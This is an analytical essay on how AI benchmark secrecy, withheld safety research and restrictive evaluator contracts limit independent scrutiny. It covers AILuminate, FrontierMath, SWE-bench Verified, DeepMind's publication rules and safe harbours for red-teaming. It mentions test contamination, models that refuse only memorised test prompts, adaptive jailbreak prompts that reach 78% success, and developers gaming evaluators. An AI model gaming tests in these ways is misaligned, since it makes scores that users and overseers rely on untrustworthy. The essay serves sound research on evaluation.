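Some makers of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models, publish a sample of their questions and keep the rest private. Unlike a restrictive licence, which a developer can loosen after release, publishing a question can't be reversed. Language models learn from text gathered from the web, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may reproduce the answers without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. On a safety benchmark, a chatbot may learn to refuse the exact prompts in the test and still comply when someone rewords them. Developers can cause this by accident or on purpose.

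Developers withhold these benchmarks' questions to keep the scores meaningful, not to earn revenue or prevent harm. But this still limits independent review, because outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, released all 43,090 prompts of an early version of its AI safety benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote that they expected to withhold some prompts from later versions, and acknowledged that this might reduce trust in the benchmark and slow the growth of knowledge about AI safety.

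### AILuminate's four tests

The next version, AILuminate 1.0, measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. MLCommons drew both at random from the same pool. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, and others use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and provides the practice set on request. It released a tenth of the practice set, 1,200 prompts, under the permissive CC BY 4.0 licence.

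MLCommons also keeps its evaluator secret. The evaluator is a group of language models that together label each answer as acceptable or not. A developer with a copy could use it to check its own chatbot's answers and block every one labeled unacceptable. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even on prompts it had never seen, but any harmful answers that the evaluator misses would still reach users.

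MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out four ways to run the benchmark.

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Results publishable | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1,200, public | Open, such as Llama Guard | No | Every prompt, answer and label |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open | No | The same, if MLCommons provides the set |
| Online practice | 12,000, by arrangement | Secret | No | Apparently, how the secret evaluator labels each answer |
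| Official | 12,000, secret | Secret | Yes | Only the grades |

MLCommons runs the official test itself. A chatbot's owner applies through a form and must provide access to the chatbot through a hosting service or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. MLCommons' descriptions of the test don't list a price. *Get Involved* lists benchmark submissions and public results among the benefits of MLCommons membership. For a company with at least 500 employees, membership cost $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee, before an increase planned for June 2025. Membership may not be necessary, since MLCommons also invites community groups and individuals to apply. For the first release, MLCommons chose to test systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest. It also let companies that sponsored the work include their systems.

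MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing results from any test except the official one. MLCommons has a good reason to stop companies from advertising practice scores, since a company could train its chatbot on the practice prompts and then choose a lenient evaluator. But the ban also covers a university group that tries the 1,200 public prompts on a chatbot and reports the results, which is hard to reconcile with the CC BY licence. The ban is part of a set of trademark rules and probably does not bind someone who never agreed to them and uses the name only to identify the test. Someone who received the practice set under MLCommons' own licence may be less free to publish results.

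### Checking an AILuminate grade

The grade depends on the percentage of a chatbot's answers that the evaluator marks as unacceptable. A chatbot is rated Excellent if this is 0.1% or less. For the other grades, MLCommons divides the chatbot's percentage by that of a reference system. The reference percentage is the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of up to 0.5 is Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 to just under 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor.

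According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, even the chatbot's owner receives only the grade report and cannot see which prompts the chatbot failed. Neither the owner nor a critic can therefore judge whether the answers that lowered the grade were really harmful. This gap is serious because Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They built the evaluator to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. They argue that these mistakes affect grades much less, because the evaluator makes the same ones when it scores the reference system.

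This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and 1% of the reference system's are. The ratio is 3, so the chatbot should be rated Poor. If the evaluator catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, the measured rates will be about 4.9% and 3.0%. The ratio falls to about 1.7, and the chatbot is rated Fair. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in a result can span more than one grade.

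The public prompts help outsiders judge the quality of the questions. If MLCommons chose them at random, any flaws in them should be about as common in the official set. The public prompts are less useful for checking a chatbot's grade. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers 1% of the time, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 0.2 percentage points with 12,000 prompts, but almost 0.6 with 1,200.

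Reviewers could learn more from the online practice test, because it uses the secret evaluator. A reviewer who can see the evaluator's labels could have people grade the same answers and estimate how often the evaluator is wrong, but could not publish that estimate under the messaging guidelines. MLCommons could instead forbid unofficial scores only in advertising, which would protect the official grade nearly as well.

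Despite sensible precautions by MLCommons, a dishonest developer has a better chance of seeing the official prompts than an academic critic does. MLCommons sends the prompts to each chatbot, so a company that hosts its own model could record them. MLCommons forbids this, asks companies for periodic declarations of compliance with its rules, and can ban offenders permanently. It also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether a chatbot does worse on new questions.

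### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark shows what can happen when a company pays for the questions used to test its own models, though it does not measure safety.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of a test that its rivals and independent reviewers could not see.

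The public learned of this arrangement in stages. Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on FrontierMath. *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the acknowledgement of OpenAI in Epoch's paper to the 20 December version. Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them only in a later statement, after contributors, researchers and the public asked questions.

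Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that their non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems, and that most believed Epoch alone would use their work. Epoch acknowledges that its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, so it cannot blame OpenAI for its failure to tell them that.

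In the LessWrong discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's early defence was that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing. Even a written promise would leave other uses open, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems. The 50-problem set was meant to guard against this, but bruce pointed out that it did not exist yet. None of this is evidence that OpenAI misused the problems, but at the time of the o3 announcement, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it had not.

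Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It withheld more from OpenAI in Tier 4, a later set of harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. Withholding both is safer than withholding only the solutions, because a company with good mathematicians can solve the problems itself.

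The split allows a simple check for over-fitting, because a model tuned to the problems OpenAI could see should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI had (18%) and ten of the 20 it did not have (50%). Epoch reasonably saw no evidence of over-fitting. But a gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the two groups were equally hard, so the withheld problems may be easier, in which case even a tuned model could do better on them. A stronger test would compare this gap with the gap for other companies' models, because those companies had seen neither group.

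### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and began a human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

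Errors of this kind distort scores badly because the grading is automatic. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets nothing. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67%. Epoch had already found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and had to give several models credit it had denied them.

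The correction came about a year and a half after Epoch announced the benchmark. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since most mathematicians could not read the problems, but it is hard to say how much. Checking one problem can take an expert a day, and few people would do that unpaid even if every problem were public. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems, so at least one outside organisation could have checked for mistakes. Outsiders still cannot check most of the corrections, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

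### The public SWE-bench tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a public benchmark of programming ability. Each task is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code to fix the bug. The model passes if its code satisfies automated tests that it has not seen. Many of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three experts, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

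Many flaws survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task's tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

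The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not look for tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that some of its model's failures were not the model's fault, but it also published evidence against its own models.

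That evidence concerned training on the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had been given the task and the correct fix, OpenAI used another model to screen out cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release history. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

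Public access therefore led to contamination, and it did not expose the errors quickly. OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, about as long as Epoch took to correct FrontierMath. Hardly anyone has a reason to spend weeks checking somebody else's test. But because SWE-bench Verified is public, anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can look up the "get_annotation" task and see whether the complaint is fair, whereas readers have to take Epoch's word for most of its 147 faulty problems.

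### How to recover some of the scrutiny

Private questions are worth having for a benchmark that people will use for years, since the SWE-bench case suggests that models eventually learn from public ones. But outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote the questions and the answer key. Benchmark makers can reduce the need for that trust without publishing the whole test.

An outside auditor could examine a random sample of the problems, promising to keep them private but remaining free to publish the error rate. If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance that ten random problems are all sound is 0.58 to the power 10, or about 0.4%. Checking ten problems would therefore almost certainly have revealed that FrontierMath had errors, provided the auditor could recognise them. With an error rate of 5%, an auditor would have to check about 60 problems for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. For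 problems as hard as FrontierMath's, that could take months of expert time, which the benchmark's funders would have to pay for. They would also have to agree to the audit, because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems. A benchmark maker should secure the right to an audit before it accepts a sponsor's money.

Publishing a random sample of the questions lets anyone do part of the auditor's job. The sample has to be random because benchmark makers who publish their best questions will make the hidden ones look better than they are. AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts are a good start, and they would be more useful if it were clear that reviewers may publish their findings.

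Benchmark makers can also publish questions after they stop using them. Vidgen and colleagues considered releasing prompts after a delay of, for example, six months. MLCommons owns its prompts and already has reserves to replace them, so it could publish each retired batch. Reviewers could then check old grades, though too late to help anyone who had relied on them to choose a chatbot. Reviewers would also need the chatbots' answers and the evaluator's labels. Some of those answers may contain dangerous instructions, which is a safety reason to show them only to vetted reviewers.

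Reviewers can test some claims without seeing the hidden questions. Ghosh and colleagues report that PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, wrote prompts that adapted to a chatbot's responses. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A fixed list of prompts, even a secret one, would not show this increase.

Some mathematics benchmarks don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems whose solutions a computer can check with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Anyone can verify a proof this way, although Epoch warns that mistakes in translating the problems into Lean may remain. No program can prove that a chatbot's answer is harmless, so safety benchmarks have no equivalent yet.

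## Safety findings that AI companies withhold, and the terms for outside testing

When a company withholds safety research, outsiders may never learn that the research exists, whereas a benchmark with private questions still produces a public score. The loss could be large because a few companies produce much of the influential research. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major US universities it tracks. Citation counts don't measure how much research those companies leave unpublished.

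### The argument that companies hoard safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "safety hoarding" when a company withholds important safety research for commercial gain. It suggests several motives. A company known as the only safe supplier can charge corporate customers for that reputation. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so publishing them improves rivals' products. If governments later tighten the law, a company that already complies can win business while the others catch up.

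The post gives two other motives, both concerning embarrassment. A company might discover a safeguard, decide that it costs too much to use, and prefer that nobody else know it exists. It might also avoid describing a danger it can't solve. For reviewers, these motives are more worrying because the hidden research is evidence about the company's own models and choices.

According to the post, innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time that a team may prefer to spend on the next model, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Companies also have sound reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working jailbreak against a model already in public use. Some safety research could make AI systems more capable in general, and models trained on papers about misbehaving AI might learn to misbehave.

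The evidence comes mostly from private conversations and online comments, and it is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that OpenAI did not publish most of their work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. These accounts can all be true, because French-Owen was describing work mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

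The evidence about Anthropic is more favorable. One of its researchers told the post's writer in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. Another later said much the same. But both were unnamed employees describing their own employer. The writer is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and the evidence supports little more than that.

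Withholding safety findings would do harm even if no company had a bad result to hide. One company could release a model without a safeguard that another had already developed. Outside researchers would have to guess which problems the companies had solved, and could waste years solving them again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might reduce this duplication. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. According to the post, the agreement's public description does not appear to cover methods for making models safer. Sharing among members would also do little for independent review, since the members are the companies whose claims need checking.

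### Google DeepMind's publication rules

More has been reported about Google DeepMind, although nearly all of it comes from one Financial Times investigation, published in April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the investigation, DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting.

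ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?* describes DeepMind's embargo as a wait of at least six months for papers in general. Fortune describes a narrower embargo, which seems more likely because DeepMind told the press that it still published hundreds of papers. Insiders replied that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible.

The most serious allegation is that DeepMind stopped research because of what it found. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to Sada Elbalad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, one blocked paper found Google's Gemini both less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. ZDNet Korea mentions only performance. These outlets were all relaying the same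 investigation, so they do not confirm one another, and the mention of safety in one second-hand account is weak evidence that Google withheld a bad safety result.

The other blocked paper described security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly feared that OpenAI would see it as retaliation. DeepMind's defence was that it practises responsible disclosure, which means telling the owner of a flawed product about the flaw before publishing it. ZDNet Korea attributes that defence to the company, while Sada Elbalad attributes it to a person close to it. That policy would explain a delay to the ChatGPT paper, but not why DeepMind would withhold a comparison that made Gemini look worse.

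In 2026 Google moved about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. A Russian news report that draws on the business site Quartz, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), quotes Helen King, who leads the team, as saying that it would keep its access to DeepMind and its computing resources, and that Google would continue to support outside publication of results. Some members of the team worried about losing independence and contact with the developers. The worry about independence is reasonable, because a department that represents Google to governments has an interest in favorable results, though the team will also no longer belong to the laboratory whose models it judges.

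Contracts also restrict what employees may say about unpublished work. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports on a Washington Post investigation of a clause that forbids DeepMind staff to disparage the company. Sofia Liguori, a former engineer, had told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google assured staff that it would not apply the clause to former employees, and its new contracts reportedly omit the restriction on speaking after leaving. Staff with older contracts want it removed from theirs too, because an assurance protects them less than a contract change would.

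Secrecy may also hurt companies commercially by driving scientists away. Fortune reports that, according to the research firm Zeki, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but pay and competition for staff changed during the same period. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as withholding research that they might once have shared.

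### Why self-driving companies keep crash data

Researchers have asked people who build self-driving cars why they withhold safety work, but no comparable study has asked AI laboratories. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations about records of crashes and near-crashes. Half worked for traditional car makers and suppliers, and half for specialists in self-driving technology. Three, including one professor, had academic affiliations. The video interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes and took place in 2023, when several companies in the industry were cutting staff or fleets.

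The interviewees saw clear benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies' cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data. Most did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, because their companies already blurred faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be partly an excuse for not sharing.

The companies were reluctant to share data mainly because of how much a rival could learn from it. One interviewee said their company found serious collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists by searching its recordings for a person lying on the ground, since the rider usually ends up there. Anyone who received the resulting dataset could learn this method. Data can also reveal a car's sensors, an unreleased prototype, or the situations in which the software fails, and it can raise questions about legal liability. It is also expensive to produce,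 and one interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling recordings in the United States.

Interviewees accepted that road safety was a public good but regarded the knowledge in their own data as company property. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to find a solution would be first to market. Another said that everybody believed they had a unique advantage. They cannot all be right, so companies probably overestimate what they would lose by sharing. The study records beliefs but does not measure how much a rival gained from any dataset.

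Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, because companies protective of their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. They acknowledge that this may have favoured people willing to talk about private practices. If so, the industry as a whole may be even more reluctant to share. The sample also reflects a Western point of view.

Much of this probably applies to AI safety datasets. A collection of jailbreaks takes human work to label, and it reveals how a developer defines harm and where its model fails. The findings apply less to methods, because a paper can explain how to train a classifier without including the training data. AI companies also have a safety reason to withhold data that car companies largely lack, since people can use a successful jailbreak at once, while crash footage is little help to someone who wants to cause a crash.

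AI companies also currently have less commercial reason than self-driving companies to withhold safety research. As the LessWrong post points out, a self-driving company has to demonstrate safety before it can put its cars into service, so safety knowledge is much of what it competes to develop. A chatbot company can release a product first and improve its safety later. AI companies would have more reason to withhold safety research if governments required proof of safety before release.

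Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, because doing so would help their company's reputation without exposing much to direct competitors. Developers who write "academic review permitted" presumably reason the same way. But Sandhaus and colleagues advise universities to refuse any partnership that does not commit to publishing adequate, replicable datasets. They also propose a shared simulator to which companies would contribute dangerous road scenarios without revealing the software that handles them. An AI company could similarly publish the types of attack it tests for while keeping its classifier private.

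### Whether exclusivity pays for safety work

Defenders of secrecy can argue that a company will spend less on safety if its rivals can copy the results for free. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses what companies gain from spending on safety, though it does not address publication directly. In the paper's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots, and a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking would damage its agency's reputation.

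Each firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the cost that such training can reduce, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. A firm's own data counts in full towards *N*. The provider's data benefits every firm but is less relevant to each one's business, so an amount *n* counts only as *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider first decides how much safety data to produce. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider and adds its own safety data, and finally the firms compete for customers.

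Tsoy finds that the competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each firm's gain comes from taking customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, since its work helps all the firms but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. With flat subscription fees, and as long as the firms still produce some safety data themselves, the provider produces the amount that would be best for the industry multiplied by φ^(1/(1 − ρ)), where φ is its share of bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, it produces a quarter of that amount. The provider has no competitor in the main model, so even complete exclusivity does not guarantee enough safety work.

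In the main model, no one can choose whether to share data, but the equations can be extended to compare secrecy with sharing. Suppose five firms have moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the reducible cost, and the provider's contribution is negligible. If each firm produces 100 units of safety data when all data is private, the five produce only about 65 units in total when all data is instantly available to everyone. This is because a firm can no longer take customers from rivals by being safer, and it can rely on the others' data. All the products are then less safe than under secrecy, as defenders of exclusivity would predict.

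But sharing is also far cheaper, because the firms pay for 65 units of data in total instead of 500. If they agreed to fund the shared pool that maximised their joint profit, it would contain about 146 units. Every product would then be safer than under secrecy, at 29% of the cost. The extension favours sharing by assuming that one firm's data works equally well for all the others. Still, it suggests that exclusivity substitutes for an agreement to share costs, and is wasteful where such an agreement is possible.

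Tsoy's model is also limited because it assumes that the firms are identical, that access to the language model changes their costs only slightly, and that the firms pay for accidents, although Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable instead. It also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give its customers bad advice, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the agency. The commercial argument for exclusivity is therefore weakest for the most dangerous risks, since the developer's customers would pay too little to reduce them even if the developer kept its methods secret.

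### What buyers can infer from silence

If companies can choose which safety results to publish, a buyer might reasonably assume that a missing result is a bad one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this reasoning in separate papers in 1981. Suppose companies have tested their classifiers, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can prove its score at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 50, so every company with a higher score has a reason to publish. Once those companies do, buyers lower their estimate for the rest to 25, and companies scoring between 25 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

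Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies withhold their worse results if publishing harms them. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing gives rivals information that hurts a company as much as a 10-point drop in buyers' estimates. A company that scored 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it ends up with 10, which is also the average score of the silent companies below it. If the harm equals 30 points, every company that scored below 60 stays silent, and their average score is 30. At 50 points or more, nobody publishes. Silence is still mildly bad news when the harm is 30 points, but buyers cannot tell a company that scored 55 from one that scored 5.

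The argument also requires buyers to know that a result exists. They usually know that a car company has crash-tested its car, but they rarely know which studies an AI laboratory has run, so they may not notice that one is missing. Lack of time to write a paper, one of the innocent explanations in the LessWrong post, can deter publication like any other burden. A laboratory may also stay silent because publishing a result would be hazardous, which has nothing to do with quality. The two papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked show why silence is hard to interpret. One contained bad news about Google, concerning Gemini's ranking, and the other described flaws in a competitor's product, ChatGPT.

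A company's failure to publish a safety result tells outsiders more when the company must have the result and would lose little by publishing it. A developer who claims that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks has almost certainly also measured how often it blocks harmless messages. Publishing that rate would reveal little to rivals, so a buyer who cannot find it has good reason to be suspicious. If companies announced important safety tests before running them, outsiders could learn as much from other missing results.

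### Evaluators' right to publish

Companies also invite outside organisations to test their models, often before release, and a contract determines what those organisations may report. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the arrangements of eight companies, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table shows the arrangements of the other five companies.

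| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access reported | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Versions from before release | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations or platforms | A model without safety training or filters | Free for independent tests of the released model; approval needed for work done before release |
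| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Queries with safety filters off | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | A model without safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | A model without safety training or filters | Free after release |

Evaluators with access to a model do not always have the right to publish their findings. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of GPT-5 without its safety training, which let them measure what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, did publish its full report. OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its own system card, the document that describes a model's tests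 and risks. Evaluators who wait until a model is released can publish freely, but by then customers are already using it.

At Google DeepMind, the outside testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's staff then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. Readers therefore see Google's interpretation of the evidence, and Google does not name the testers. Z.ai offers the most generous publishing terms, but its evaluator is subordinate to a Chinese ministry and may have other reasons to withhold findings, which would make the right to publish less valuable.

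When a company can edit safety reports, readers have less reason to trust even the reports it leaves unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators find a serious flaw in 30% of models and companies delete the finding from a third of those reports. Out of 100 reports, 70 would show no serious flaw because the evaluators found none, and another 10 because a company removed the finding. For one in eight of these 80 clean reports, the evaluators knew of a serious flaw. If evaluators could publish freely, that share would be close to zero.

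Companies have good reasons to read a report before it is published, since it might contain instructions for making a weapon or describe an unreleased product. An NDA could allow the company to remove such details but forbid it to change the evaluator's conclusion or block the report. It could also require the published version to mark each deletion and state whether it was made for safety or commercial reasons. These terms would protect legitimate secrets, and readers would lose little.

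Time also limits what evaluators can find. The longest continuous access OpenAI reported giving before release was between two and three weeks, compared with three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 also finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Such tests can inform a decision about public release, but they come too late to prevent harm from internal use.

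### Testing without an invitation

Most researchers use a company's product as ordinary customers, without a separate contract, so the company's terms of service apply to them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the research that reveals flaws, such as attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The companies wrote these rules to deter misuse, but they could also use them to close a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. It gave no refunds, so the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars.

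The paper reports that researchers responded by choosing safer topics, delaying their work or sharing results only with close contacts. It cautions that its evidence comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and leaves out people who avoided the field. Many testers preferred Meta's Llama models because they could download and attack them without an account that the company could close. If that is right, outsiders may know more about the flaws of downloadable models than about those of more widely used products.

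Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its system in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, and would waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Swiss Post had already made a comparable legal promise to people who test its voting software.

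The proposal also addresses who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but they kept that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues objected that a company could then withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. They proposed that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers for access, or that companies let researchers appeal suspensions through a transparent process, ideally with independent review. A company's safe harbour could not protect anyone from criminal law, which matters for tests of whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures.

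OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The second phrase has the same ambiguity as "academic review permitted", since it might exclude a rival's safety team or a freelance consultant. The proposal would protect people based on how they behave rather than where they work. In 2025 some of the same researchers called for standard reports of AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to all affected companies, which suggests they did not consider the problem solved.

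Competitors face an additional restriction. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. So an exception for safety testing can work even between direct competitors. But if the exception depends on the tested company's goodwill, the rival has a reason to be tactful about what it finds. Written terms that let any customer run safety tests and publish the results would remove much of that pressure.

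Researchers also sought a new exemption from the ban on breaking technical locks in US copyright law. The ban already has an exemption for security research, and a petition mentioned by Longpre and colleagues asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office was sympathetic to the research but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, including their terms and account suspensions, and not from the ban. An exemption would not have reopened a suspended account, so the companies' own promises matter more for most researchers.

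### Embedded evaluators and redacted reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could fill some gaps in the 2025 arrangements. They could examine a model before the company's own staff begin to rely on it, and they might learn of safety research that the company never publishes. The LessWrong post had similarly proposed that auditors under an NDA see all of a company's safety research and certify whether it was sufficiently open.

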